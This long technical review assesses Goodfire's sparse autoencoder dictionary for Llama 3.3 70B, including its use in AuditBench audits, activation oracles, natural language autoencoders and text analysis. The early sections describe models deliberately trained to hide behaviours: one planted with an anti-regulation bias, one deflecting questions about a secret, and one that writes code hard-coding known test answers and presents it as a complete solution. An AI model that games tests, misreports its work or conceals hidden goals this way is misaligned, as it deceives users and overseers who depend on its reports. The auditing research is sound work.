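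An increase from one run to eight would occur by chance in fewer than 1% of such comparisons. However, Sheshadri and colleagues picked this example from 56 models, and they had tuned the filter's threshold on 12 models that included this one. The labels name the right subject, so the tool probably did help, but it was the weakest of the four tools they report as helping here. The investigator found the bias in 14 runs with activation oracles, which describe activations in words, and in 15 each with prefilled responses and text completion, using many prompts at once.

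When another model can't solve a programming problem, it writes code that returns the expected answers to the known test cases and presents this as a complete solution. The SAE tool listed a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is close to the right subject. But the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never gave the model an impossible problem with visible tests.

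In both cases, the feature labels named a subject but not what the model did with it. The investigator could get from "AI governance" to the planted bias just by asking for the model's opinion, but to get from "competitive programming" to hard-coded answers, it had to think of a specific way to cheat and create a task where the model might use it. The labels of deception features may have the same weakness.

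### The dictionary, the fine-tuning or the investigator

The poor results with the SAE are partly due to the investigator, Haiku 4.5. Even with summaries that plainly described the peppy model's rising enthusiasm, it misidentified the behaviour as sycophancy. The summaries were in ordinary English and came from conversations, so a better SAE would not have prevented the mistake. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model, and a stronger one might have given the programming model an unsolvable task. However, the same investigator found the bias against regulation far more often with activation oracles, so its weaknesses don't fully explain the poor results with the SAE.

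Goodfire trained the dictionary on the original Llama, which may also be a problem. Fine-tuning might create directions for which the dictionary has no feature, and the SAE would then split them among existing features or leave them in the reconstruction error. But the dictionary still works to some extent on fine-tuned models. Features related to the planted behaviour appeared in both AuditBench cases. In the Base64 study, the investigator scored 19.9% with labels from the fine-tuned model and 6.0% with labels from the original Llama, so fine-tuning changed the activations in a way the dictionary could partly capture. However, Llama had already learned about all these subjects before fine-tuning, and a wholly new concept would be a harder test. Measuring how well the SAE reconstructs the fine-tuned models' activations would show how much it misses.

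The dictionary itself loses some information. In the Base64 study, the investigator did better using direct comparisons of layer-50 activations with embeddings than using features from the same activations. Part of that loss comes from showing only five features, and the gap between labels and tokens shows that the labels lose more.

The choice of prompts may matter even more. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that their own results were weaker because a model doesn't need to represent its secret while deflecting questions about it. Their third model, another Gemma 2 9B, illustrates this. It gave hints about a secret word, and SAE features presented as tokens raised the investigator's success from 42.1% to 84.7% while it was giving hints, but only from 1.1% to 2.9% when it refused direct demands for the word.

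AuditBench's SAE tool used direct questions of this kind, which the models had been trained to deflect. This could also explain why the confession training made tools that use activations less effective, even though it targeted only prompts and prefilled responses. On models with the stricter training, these tools did on average 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone. The result surprised a commenter on the *AuditBench* forum post, who considered it meaningful evidence against using interpretability to find hidden behaviour. Another replied that it counts mainly against current methods, since researchers have explored only a small part of what is possible.

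A fairer test of the dictionary would record features while the model does many kinds of ordinary work, including coding and policy discussions, and list the features whose activations differ most from those in the original Llama. The programming model would then have a chance to cheat while the SAE was running. Until someone runs such a test, AuditBench is stronger evidence against this particular SAE tool than against the dictionary.

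### Tools that describe activations in plain language

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It learns from questions whose answers are known from the text that produced the activations. For AuditBench, the researchers asked an oracle the same question five times about each token's activation at layer 40.

Oracles were one of the two strongest tools that use Llama's internals. On document-trained models with the milder confession training, they beat chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours. One likely reason is that an oracle describes the activation as a whole, while an investigator using the SAE tool has to combine up to 50 separate labels. The earlier layer may also have helped. However, oracles are also noisy, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that the oracles' answers were sometimes too general to be useful.

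*Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports better results on AuditBench than any of these tools achieved. An introspection adapter is a small set of added weights that makes a fine-tuned model report the behaviours it has learned. The researchers trained one adapter on models with other planted behaviours, then applied it to the AuditBench models. The adapter doesn't read activations, so it doesn't explain how the model represents its behaviour.

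Anthropic introduced another alternative in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the SAE's list of features with a passage of English. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$. Another, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimizes:

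$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2$$

AR is the reconstructor, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over activations and descriptions. This is the SAE's reconstruction error, with English in place of the feature activations. The description is already readable, so there is no separate labelling step. To stabilise training, the developers first fine-tune both models on activations paired with Claude's summaries of the preceding text, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026).

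Investigators using natural language autoencoders (NLAs) beat the baselines on an automated test with a deliberately misaligned model. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their quantitative evaluations on three Claude models, and AuditBench didn't include NLAs, so neither study shows how NLAs compare with Goodfire's dictionary on Llama. Anthropic has released the training code, which makes such a comparison possible.

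The main weakness of NLAs is that their descriptions contain invented details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that as training continues, the descriptions become more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but contain more unsupported claims. Chen attributes part of the problem to training the reconstructor to predict a single activation. Suppose one description fits the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally well, and another fits (0, 1) and (0, −1). The best single prediction is (0, 0) in both cases, with a squared error of 1, so training doesn't favour the description that fits the real activation. Chen's version models the whole range of activations that fit a description. In tests on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, it kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

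*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested NLAs on tasks such as noticing that a model has silently made something up. Every score improved early in training, but some fell when training continued. Changes to the method reduced the number of false claims and let an NLA use activations from several layers and tokens at once.

False details slow an investigation. In AuditBench, steering models towards honesty produced false confessions of misalignment, and the investigator wasted time following them up. An SAE label can also be wrong, but it belongs to a fixed feature, so researchers can check it against new text or set the feature to zero and see what changes. They can also count how often the same feature activates across thousands of documents, which is harder to do with descriptions that are worded differently each time.

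## Using the Llama dictionary to analyse text

Jiang and colleagues used Goodfire's dictionary to study text rather than Llama. They had Llama 3.3 70B read documents written by people or by other models, and recorded which features became active. This gives each document a list of labelled properties, which researchers can count, compare and search across thousands of documents. They found quirks in several well-known models this way, though language models that read the text directly often found the same ones.

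### From tokens to a list of properties

For each document, the researchers apply the SAE at every token and keep each feature's highest activation:

$$v_i = \max_t a_{t,i}$$

Here $a_{t,i}$ is the activation of feature $i$ on token $t$. Suppose a dictionary has three features and the documents are "Which volcano?" and "Sorry, volcanoes vary".

| Document | Token | Volcanoes | Apologies | Questions |
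|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| | volcano | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| | ? | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | Sorry | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| | volcanoes | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| | vary | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first document becomes (5, 0, 4) and the second (4, 3, 0). Many of the analyses use only whether a feature was active at all, which gives (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). Both documents mention volcanoes, but only the first contains a question and only the second contains an apology.

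*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* describes an earlier method that also turns text into SAE features, but uses them to explain a known outcome, such as how many clicks a headline gets. Jiang and colleagues' method doesn't need an outcome, so it can find patterns that nobody was looking for.

### Differences between collections of text

To compare two collections, the researchers calculate the share of documents in which each feature is active and look for the largest differences. They first tested this on known differences, using chat responses in different tones and film descriptions from different genres. GPT-5 rated how well the top five features matched the real difference on a scale from 0 to 1. The SAE averaged 0.80 for tones and 0.75 for genres. When GPT-5 instead read both collections and described the main difference in a sentence, its descriptions scored 0.78 and 0.90.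 For obvious differences, asking a language model therefore works about as well or better.

The harder test compared different models' responses to the same 1,000 chat prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash relabelled the 200 features that differed most between the models, using texts that did and didn't activate them, and condensed the new labels into at most ten hypotheses. A judge model then checked every response for the property each hypothesis described. In two baselines without an SAE, Gemini compared the responses directly, then summarized the differences in one baseline and clustered them in the other.

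Grok-4 clarified ambiguities about 20 percentage points more often than any of nine other leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. For example, a riddle about eggs in a carton ended with the question of how many had left "the basket". Grok-4 pointed out that there was no basket earlier in the riddle and answered several possible versions of the question. It also invited the user to continue the conversation 46 percentage points more often than the others.

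The clustering baseline found the invitations too, with almost the same difference, and a tendency to acknowledge ambiguity (18 points). These discoveries therefore didn't require the SAE. Its advantages were that its hypotheses described larger differences on average and that it processed fewer tokens:

| Comparison | SAE | Baseline, summarized | Baseline, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, each against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
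| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna-7B | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without system prompts | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

The reported saving is two- to eightfold. It is largest in the first row because Llama reads each response once and the features are then reused for all three comparisons, while the baselines start again for each one. The saving is measured in tokens, and a token read by Llama 70B counts the same as one read by Gemini Flash, so the saving in money could be larger or smaller.

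In the last comparison, telling Gemini that it was being evaluated made its answers to coding problems more structured, by 19 points. Telling it that it was being deployed had a similar effect, so Gemini may be responding to having a system prompt rather than to being evaluated.

### A stronger baseline

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared the SAE method with an improved language-model baseline on three pairs of models. They generated hypotheses from 1,000 real chat prompts and tested them on 500 others. The two methods were about equally accurate, and their hypotheses were similarly interesting and applied about equally often. The baseline's hypotheses were more abstract. For example, when a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used more tables, the baseline reported more tables, while the SAE method reported more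 pipe and hyphen characters.

Kempf and colleagues also object to ranking hypotheses by the difference in frequency. If a property applies to a share $f$ of response pairs, and predicts the right model in a share $a$ of those, the difference is

$$f\,(2a - 1)$$

One of the models was a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that it gives harmful advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of pairs, for a difference of 0.034. The hypothesis that its answers are shorter was right 94.2% of the time and applied to 82.6% of pairs, for a difference of 0.73. Ranking hypotheses by this difference would therefore put shorter answers far above harmful advice.

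The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Kempf and colleagues compared models only in pairs, and in pairwise comparisons Jiang and colleagues also found that the SAE's hypotheses captured no more of what was distinctive than the baselines' did. The SAE had its clearest lead when Jiang and colleagues compared one model with nine others, which Kempf and colleagues did not test.

### Unexpected correlations

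The second task is to find properties that occur together more often than chance would predict. For features $i$ and $j$, Jiang and colleagues use normalized pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\log P(i,j)}$$

$P(i)$ is the share of documents in which feature $i$ is active, and $P(i,j)$ is the share in which features $i$ and $j$ are both active. The score is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they only ever appear together. Suppose that out of 1,000 documents, 10 are in Croatian and 20 contain emojis, including all the Croatian ones. The expected overlap by chance is 0.2 documents. The actual overlap is 10, which is 50 times as many, so the score is log 50 / log 100 = 0.85.

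The dictionary has about two billion pairs of features, and many strong correlations are trivial, such as the one between dogs and pets. The researchers therefore keep only pairs whose labels have different meanings.

The method was tested on 990 documents from the Pile plus ten texts with a planted correlation. The planted texts were Croatian with many emojis, baseball rules in slang, or conservative economic opinions in academic prose. The SAE method recovered the correlations. A language model that read all 1,000 documents found them only in some runs, depending on document order.

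In a larger test, the language model processed 10,000 documents in ten batches. When 0.5% of the documents were planted, it detected the Croatian emojis in two batches and the baseball slang in four. The SAE method still found planted correlations at 0.1%. But the language model could report only ten correlations per batch, while the SAE method returned a list that also included irrelevant pairs. The researchers picked out the relevant pairs with keywords chosen for the planted texts, so a user who doesn't know what to look for would have to read the list.

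In 5,000 internet comments, features for offensive language occurred together with features for race, gender and religion. In the Pile, question-and-answer features occurred with software features, and biographical features with features for lists of categories. The first pair came from Stack Exchange pages and the second from Wikipedia pages. Both sites are well-known sources of the Pile, so these pairings mainly confirm that the method works.

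### Grouping texts by how people write

Researchers usually group texts with embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The individual numbers don't have labels, so it is hard to group texts by style instead of subject.

A user can drop unwanted SAE features when comparing documents. Jiang and colleagues measure the similarity of two documents by dividing the number of features they share by the number active in either. The two volcano documents share one of three features, so their similarity is 1/3. Without the volcano feature, their similarity is 0.

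The researchers applied this to 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, keeping the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning". Embeddings grouped the solutions by subject, such as money or travel times, even when the researchers asked for grouping by reasoning style. The SAE grouped them by how they were written. One group used "first" and "then", another used "so" and "since", and the third consisted of bare calculations. A judge model given only descriptions of the three groups assigned 55% to 75% of the solutions to the same group as the SAE, compared with about a third expected by chance.

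The method failed to sort tweets by sentiment or emotion, as did the general-purpose embeddings. The method weights every feature equally, so if the dictionary has many features for sadness and few for surprise, it may separate kinds of sadness rather than separate sadness from surprise.

### Searching for a property

The last task is to find texts with a given property, such as hedging. The researchers select features whose labels match the query, have a language model rank them by relevance, and score each document by a weighted sum of the features' activations. They tested this on six collections of 10,000 texts, with 30 to 50 queries per collection.

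The measure is average precision. For each relevant document, it takes the share of documents ranked up to and including that one that are relevant, then averages these shares. If a query has two relevant documents, ranked first and fourth, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. The table compares the SAE with the strongest baseline, in which a language model writes example phrases and an OpenAI embedding model finds texts similar to them.

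| Collection | Embeddings | SAE | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chat responses | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| R1's reasoning | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| The Pile | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

Compared with this baseline, the SAE did well on short stories and poorly on chat prompts, so it is less clear that it is weak on text unlike chat logs. Combining the two methods gave the best result on every collection except R1's reasoning.

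The SAE is most useful for finding texts that have a property without mentioning it. It scored 0.532 at finding responses stuck in a repetitive loop, compared with 0.129 for the embeddings. A plain embedding search returned texts about loops, while the SAE returned texts that repeated themselves. But the SAE scored only 0.110 at finding requests to write a story, compared with 0.719 for the embeddings. It also did badly at finding sexually explicit text in the Pile (0.063 compared with 0.436), perhaps partly because Goodfire had removed features for such material.

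### OpenAI's models and Tulu-3

Jiang and colleagues used the method to study how OpenAI's models changed from GPT-3.5 Turbo through GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. They looked for features that became more common with every model. About one feature in 120 would do this by chance, or more than 500 in this dictionary, so they concentrated on the largest increases and had a judge model check them. Each generation gave more nuanced explanations than the last, acknowledging trade-offs. From GPT-4.1 on, the models began to offer follow-up help tailored to the user.

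The researchers also looked for pairs of prompt and response features that increasingly appeared together. From about 70 such pairs, they chose one that suggested that, during role-play, newer models describe objects as if they were alive. They tested this on 185 new role-play prompts and found a clear rise, and GPT-5 did it almost every time.

The other case study concerns Tulu-3, an open model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B. In 10,000 of its training examples, features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt correlated with features for "hope" in the response. This was because many of the solutions ended with "I hope it is correct", a sentence that came from a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the data. The language-model baseline missed this correlation.

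The researchers tested whether Tulu-3 had learned the habit by writing new prompts that varied each suspected trigger separately. Tulu-3 used the phrase when a mathematics problem had several parts and a character, and sometimes when a coding problem did. Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B never used it. This is the study's strongest result because changing the prompts tested the cause directly.

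### Why poor features do less harm here

A feature used for text analysis only has to be active where the property in its label is present, whereas one used for steering has to cause the labelled behaviour. The "hope" features led to the discovery of Tulu-3's odd sentence, and this did not depend on whether they could make Llama sound hopeful. Echo features make a behaviour hard to suppress when steering, but in text analysis they only produce similar hypotheses, which a language model can merge.

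Wrong labels are also easier to fix. The researchers' earlier post, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, reports that 537 features share the label "Offensive request from the user", and that a feature labelled as being about black holes simply responds to the word "black". A language model can rewrite such labels using the texts under study, and the judge model can reject hypotheses that the texts don't support.

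But the judge can't supply a hypothesis that the SAE missed. A feature may be missing from the dictionary, fail to activate because of absorption, or have a label so wrong that a search never selects it. The researchers also relied mainly on Gemini 2.5 Flash both to write and to check the hypotheses, so the model could make the same mistake in both steps.

### Length, context and hidden behaviour

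A feature has more chances to activate in a longer document. In Kempf and colleagues' test, the fine-tuned Qwen model's answers averaged 68 tokens and the original model's averaged 496. A feature active at random on one token in 1,000 would appear in about 7% of 68-token answers and 39% of 496-token answers. Many features could therefore differ in frequency between the two models just because of answer length. The difference in length never appeared in the SAE method's results, though it did appear in the baseline's.

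Jiang and colleagues also ran Llama on responses without their prompts. Kempf and colleagues point out that "Yes, you should do it" means something different after a question about helping a friend than after a question about hurting a friend. Their version runs Llama on the prompt and response together but counts only features active on the response.

Neither method can find behaviour that doesn't show in the text. Kempf and colleagues tested both on Cywiński and colleagues' Gemma model, which assumes the user is female. Neither the SAE nor the baseline detected the assumption, because it hardly ever appeared in the model's answers. The investigator in the original study had done much better with SAE features from Gemma's own activations.

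Jiang and colleagues analysed only texts shorter than 2,048 tokens, the limit of Goodfire's API. Their toolkit, *InterpEmbed*, can load Goodfire's public SAEs and save the activations for later analyses, so the method can still be used now that the API is gone. The method also works with smaller reading models, though less well on chat responses. Nobody has shown how well it works on long documents such as agent transcripts.

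## Feature quality compared with smaller models

Nobody has published enough measurements to say whether Goodfire's features for Llama 3.3 70B are better or worse than those for smaller models. The most direct comparison, in an appendix to the text-analysis study by Jiang and colleagues, found the 70B features more accurate than Goodfire's 8B ones on chat and about equally accurate on other text. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes mostly from small models. Much of it suggests that 65,536 features are too few for a model of this size.

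### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison needs several measures, because an autoencoder can do well on one and badly on another. The usual measures are reconstruction error and the increase in the model's loss, but label accuracy, sensitivity and usefulness in tasks such as classification or steering also matter. Sensitivity is the share of texts fitting a feature's label on which the feature activates. If a feature activates only on texts about volcanoes, the label "volcanoes" is accurate, but the feature's sensitivity is poor if it misses half of those texts.

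Goodfire published only the L0 for its 70B dictionary. Jiang and colleagues list label scores for about 30 of its features, ranging from 72.5% to 100%. But they wrote new labels for these features and listed only those that scored above 70%, so the scores don't represent the average feature. Even these figures seem to be missing for the R1 and Kimi dictionaries. Delisle and Tan scored their own dictionary for Llama 3.1 70B, but they trained it on too little text for its scores to be used as an estimate of the quality of Goodfire's.

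Steering results for Goodfire's two Llama dictionaries are hard to interpret. Sprejer and colleagues found that AutoSteer left the 70B model's answers more coherent than the 8B model's. The 70B features may be cleaner, or a larger model may tolerate more disturbance. The 70B model also corrects itself more often than the 8B model while steered.

Published figures for explained variance may not be comparable, because papers calculate it differently. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares the squared error with the activations' squared distance from their average. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) compares it with the activations' full squared length. Suppose the activations are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and an SAE reconstructs both as (10, 0). The squared error is 1 and the squared length is 101, so the *Llama Scope* formula gives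 99%. The average activation is also (10, 0), so the squared distance from the average is 1 and the *Sanity Checks* formula gives 0%. A comparison of two models would have to use the same formula, the same text and similar levels of sparsity.

### Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope

Llama Scope, by He and colleagues, is a set of 256 SAEs for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, with two widths at each of four points in all 32 layers. Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* has 14 groups of SAEs, which also cover every layer but only the residual stream. According to a comparison of open collections in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen-Scope is also limited because Alibaba trained the SAEs on private data, and mostly on base models instead of the chat versions that people use. Goodfire trained its Llama dictionaries on a chat model with public data, but they cover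 only one layer.

| Dictionary | Length of activation vector | Features | Expansion factor | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire, Llama 3.3 70B | 8,192 | 65,536 | 8 | 121 |
| Goodfire, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 65,536 | 16 | 91 |
| Goodfire, DeepSeek R1, mathematics | 7,168 | 28,672 | 4 | 128 |
| Llama Scope, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 32,768 or 131,072 | 8 or 32 | 50 |
| Qwen-Scope, Qwen3.5 27B | 5,120 | 81,920 | 16 | 50 or 100 |
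| Qwen-Scope, Qwen3.5 35B (mixture of experts) | 2,048 | 32,768 or 131,072 | 16 or 64 | 50 or 100 |

The sparse autoencoder for Qwen3.5 27B has a quarter more features than the one for Llama 3.3 70B, although the model is less than half the size. To capture finer distinctions in its mixture-of-experts models, Alibaba used up to 64 times as many features as the activation vector has dimensions, compared with 4 times as many in Goodfire's dictionary for R1.

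He et al. measured reconstruction and loss for all 256 SAEs. At layer 15, replacing the residual stream with the wider SAE's reconstruction raised the base model's loss by 0.162. When they applied the same SAE to the chat version of Llama on real chat histories, the loss rose by only 0.090, which means the model gives the correct next token about 9% less probability on average. They suspect that chat is easier to predict from an imperfectly reconstructed activation. They also found no recognizable pattern in about 10% of the features they checked by hand.

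Llama Scope also tested long contexts, a suspected weakness of Goodfire's dictionary. Its training texts were at most 1,024 tokens long. On documents of 8,192 tokens, the reconstruction error near the end was only 12% higher than on the training data, and the L0 rose from 50 to 55. If Goodfire's dictionary behaves similarly, long contexts should degrade it only moderately.

Alibaba reports that almost all of its SAEs have a negligible number of dead features. It also tested whether a few features could detect toxic text without any further training. For each layer of two models, with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, the team found the features that were active more often in 2,000 toxic English texts than in 2,000 clean ones. It then flagged a new text if any of the top few features was active. The score was F1, which combines how often the flags are right with how many toxic texts they catch.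 Suppose the features flag 100 texts, of which 60 are toxic, and miss another 20 toxic ones. The flags are right 60% of the time and catch 75% of the toxic texts, so F1 is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.75}{0.6 + 0.75} = 0.67$$

Both models scored above 0.90 on 1,000 other texts at the best layer. These scores are probably a little too high because the team used the same texts to choose that layer. The test would be awkward to repeat with Goodfire's 70B dictionary because the company removed features for harmful content from it.

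### How many features a 70B model needs

In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained SAEs on models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family and found that the larger models needed more features to reach the same reconstruction error. OpenAI's largest dictionary for GPT-4 had 16 million features, and Anthropic's largest for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million, according to a comparison by He and colleagues. Those are about 250 and 520 times the number Goodfire used for Llama 3.3 70B. Neither company disclosed the size of its model, so the figures don't give a rule for how many features a 70B model needs.

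Anthropic found that about 65% of the features in its 34-million-feature SAE were dead. Claude could name every London borough, but even this SAE had features for only about 60% of them. Each borough comes up so rarely in the training text that a feature for it hardly reduces the average error, so an SAE with a limited number of features learns more common things instead. Larger models can recall more rare facts of this kind, which is probably one reason they need SAEs with more features.

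Korznikov and colleagues found the same bias toward common features in synthetic data, where they knew the true features. They created 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others, and trained four types of SAE, each wide enough to represent all 3,200. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three types only 7% to 9%, nearly all from the most common ones. All four still explained 71% of the variance. Extra width therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE will find rare features.

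Wider dictionaries do seem to help with real models. Llama Scope's wider SAE at layer 15 has a feature for Brexit, while the closest match in the narrower one is a general feature for historical movements. Jiang and colleagues repeated some of their text analysis with dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. The 16,000-feature dictionary did not reveal the planted link between Croatian and emojis, probably because it had no feature labelled as Croatian or Slavic. The 65,000-feature dictionary revealed some of the planted links, though with much more noise than the Llama dictionary. When Jiang and colleagues searched texts for a property, dictionary width mattered more than model size. Gemma 2 2B and 9B did about equally well with 16,000 features each.

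The gains in reconstruction soon shrink, as Koriagin and colleagues found on Llama 3.1 8B, while the number of activations to store keeps growing.

Another disadvantage of wider dictionaries is lower sensitivity. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model texts that activate a feature, without a label describing the feature, and asked for ten similar texts. They then counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. Their main test used a million-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2B from Lieberum and colleagues' collection. Of 1,347 features with very good interpretability scores, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

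Human judges called 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples, so the failures were not caused by poor texts. Average sensitivity fell as width increased from 65,000 to a million features. However, Tian and colleagues had to exclude features that were too rare or needed a long context, which were about half of the features at the smallest width and 79% at the largest.

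Goodfire's choice of 65,536 features is easier to justify for steering than for a full account of what Llama represents. The dictionary probably covers the common concepts in chat, and its features may be more sensitive than those of a larger dictionary, though nobody has measured this. It almost certainly lacks many of the specialized concepts that a 70B model has learned.

### The 70B and 8B dictionaries on the same texts

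Goodfire's two Llama dictionaries are well suited to comparison because they have the same width and were trained on the same chat logs. On an average token, the 70B dictionary uses a third more features than the 8B one to reconstruct a vector with twice as many dimensions.

Jiang and colleagues believe that Goodfire trained the autoencoders for both models with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the number of active features only on average. But Goodfire's own account points to a sparsity penalty, and an L0 of 91 or 121 looks more like the result of a penalty than a number a designer would choose. Either way, the training method is probably the same for both.

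To compare the features, Jiang and colleagues collected 1,000 texts each from the Pile, biology abstracts and GPT-5's replies to chat prompts. For each collection, they randomly chose 100 features that were active in more than a tenth of the texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a new label for each feature from ten texts that activated it and ten that didn't. It then judged which of the 1,000 texts matched the label, and the researchers compared these judgments with the feature's activity to calculate an F1 score. A low score could mean that the feature is active on unrelated texts or that it misses relevant ones, so the test covers part of what Tian and colleagues call sensitivity.

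The typical 70B feature scored significantly higher than the typical 8B feature on GPT-5's replies, but the two sets of features did about equally well on the Pile and the biology abstracts. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a larger model gives better features for text like the SAE's training data and makes little difference for other text.

The researchers also ran the test with Goodfire's original labels, which describe how each feature behaves on chat. The 70B scores were similar across the three collections, while the 8B scores varied more. The labels therefore seem to carry over fairly well to other kinds of text. The researchers think better scores will require more fundamental changes to SAEs, not just a bigger model.

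This experiment is the best available evidence on model size, but it probably understates the advantage of a larger model. A feature active in a tenth of all texts represents something common, such as a list or a polite opening, and an 8B model can represent those well too. The 70B model should have a greater advantage on rarer and subtler concepts, which the test left out. The experiment also can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of the 70B model's smaller expansion factor. If 65,536 features are a tighter limit for the 70B model, a wider dictionary might show a larger difference.

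### Too few active features

Some researchers doubt the quality of SAE features in models of any size. Their evidence comes from artificial data and language models with at most 8 billion parameters, so it may not fully apply to Goodfire's larger dictionaries.

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that most SAEs have too few active features per token, and that this corrupts the features. The toy dictionary from the first section can show why. Suppose 40% of tokens have the activation (1, 0), which is "right", another 40% have (1, 1), which is "right" plus "up", and the rest are zero. If the SAE can use only one feature at a time, a correct "right" feature misses the "up" part of every (1, 1) token. This gives a squared error of 1 on those tokens, or 0.4 on average over all tokens. If "right" instead tilts upwards, to a direction proportional to (0.6, 0.4), the average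 error falls to 0.15. Training therefore favours the tilted feature, although it no longer represents a single concept.

The same thing happened in a larger simulation with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE limited to an L0 of 5 learned mixed features and had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the correct features with the same limit had an error of 4.88. A researcher who compared the two by reconstruction error would reject the correct one. Concepts that rarely occur together cause a similar problem, because the feature learned for each includes a small negative component of the other.

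To detect mixing in a real model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure how similar the feature directions are to one another:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert$$

This is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the $n$ directions $d_i$. If many features contain a little of the same extra concept, their directions become more alike and the average rises. The researchers trained SAEs with different L0s on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The measure rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. The features were best at detecting properties of text at an L0 of around 200. Most open SAEs have an L0 below 100.

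Goodfire's L0 of 121 is probably also too low by this standard. The SAEs in these tests had 32,768 features, and the researchers expect wider dictionaries to need a higher L0. But 121 is closer to their recommended range than Llama Scope's 50 or either of Qwen-Scope's settings, so Goodfire's dictionary may be better on this point than many of those for smaller models. Anyone can calculate $c_{\text{dec}}$ from Goodfire's public file, but one value means little without values from dictionaries with other L0s for the same model.

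There may also be no single correct L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs that, at an L0 of 750, some features of Gemma 2 2B were active too often and others too rarely. They describe their measure as better at ruling out bad settings than at finding the best one. They also suspect that mixed features help explain disappointing steering results such as AxBench's. Steering with a mixed feature pushes the model towards several concepts at once, in combinations that may never occur in normal text.

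### Random directions

Korznikov and colleagues raise a more basic doubt. They found that SAEs did almost as well as normal on the usual tests when part of the network kept its random starting values. In one version, they left the feature directions random and trained only the encoder, and in another, they left the encoder's weights random. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move a little but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point.

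| Measure | Normal SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting properties with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The researchers used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They conclude that good scores on these tests don't prove that an SAE has found meaningful features.

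However, training can still change the soft-frozen directions substantially. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a real concept, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, while a random direction in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically has a similarity of only about 0.02 to any given concept. When only the encoder is trained, it can still learn when each feature should be active, which is most of what the interpretability test measures. These points don't explain everything, since the partly random SAEs also did well at changing facts, which depends on directions too.

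Nobody has trained a partly random dictionary as a baseline for a 70B model. Some experiments with Goodfire's dictionary used randomly chosen features as controls, including McKenzie and colleagues' test of the 26 features linked to Llama's restarts. These controls can show that the chosen features affect the model differently from others in the same dictionary, but not that a partly random dictionary would have failed to supply a similar set.

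### Whether the benchmarks can tell good features from bad

If partly random SAEs score almost as well as normal ones, the tests may be flawed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines six measures from SAEBench, the most widely used collection of SAE tests. Chanin repeated each one with different random seeds, followed the scores while SAEs were training, and checked some of the measures on artificial data with known features. The real SAEs he followed through training were all for Gemma 2 2B.

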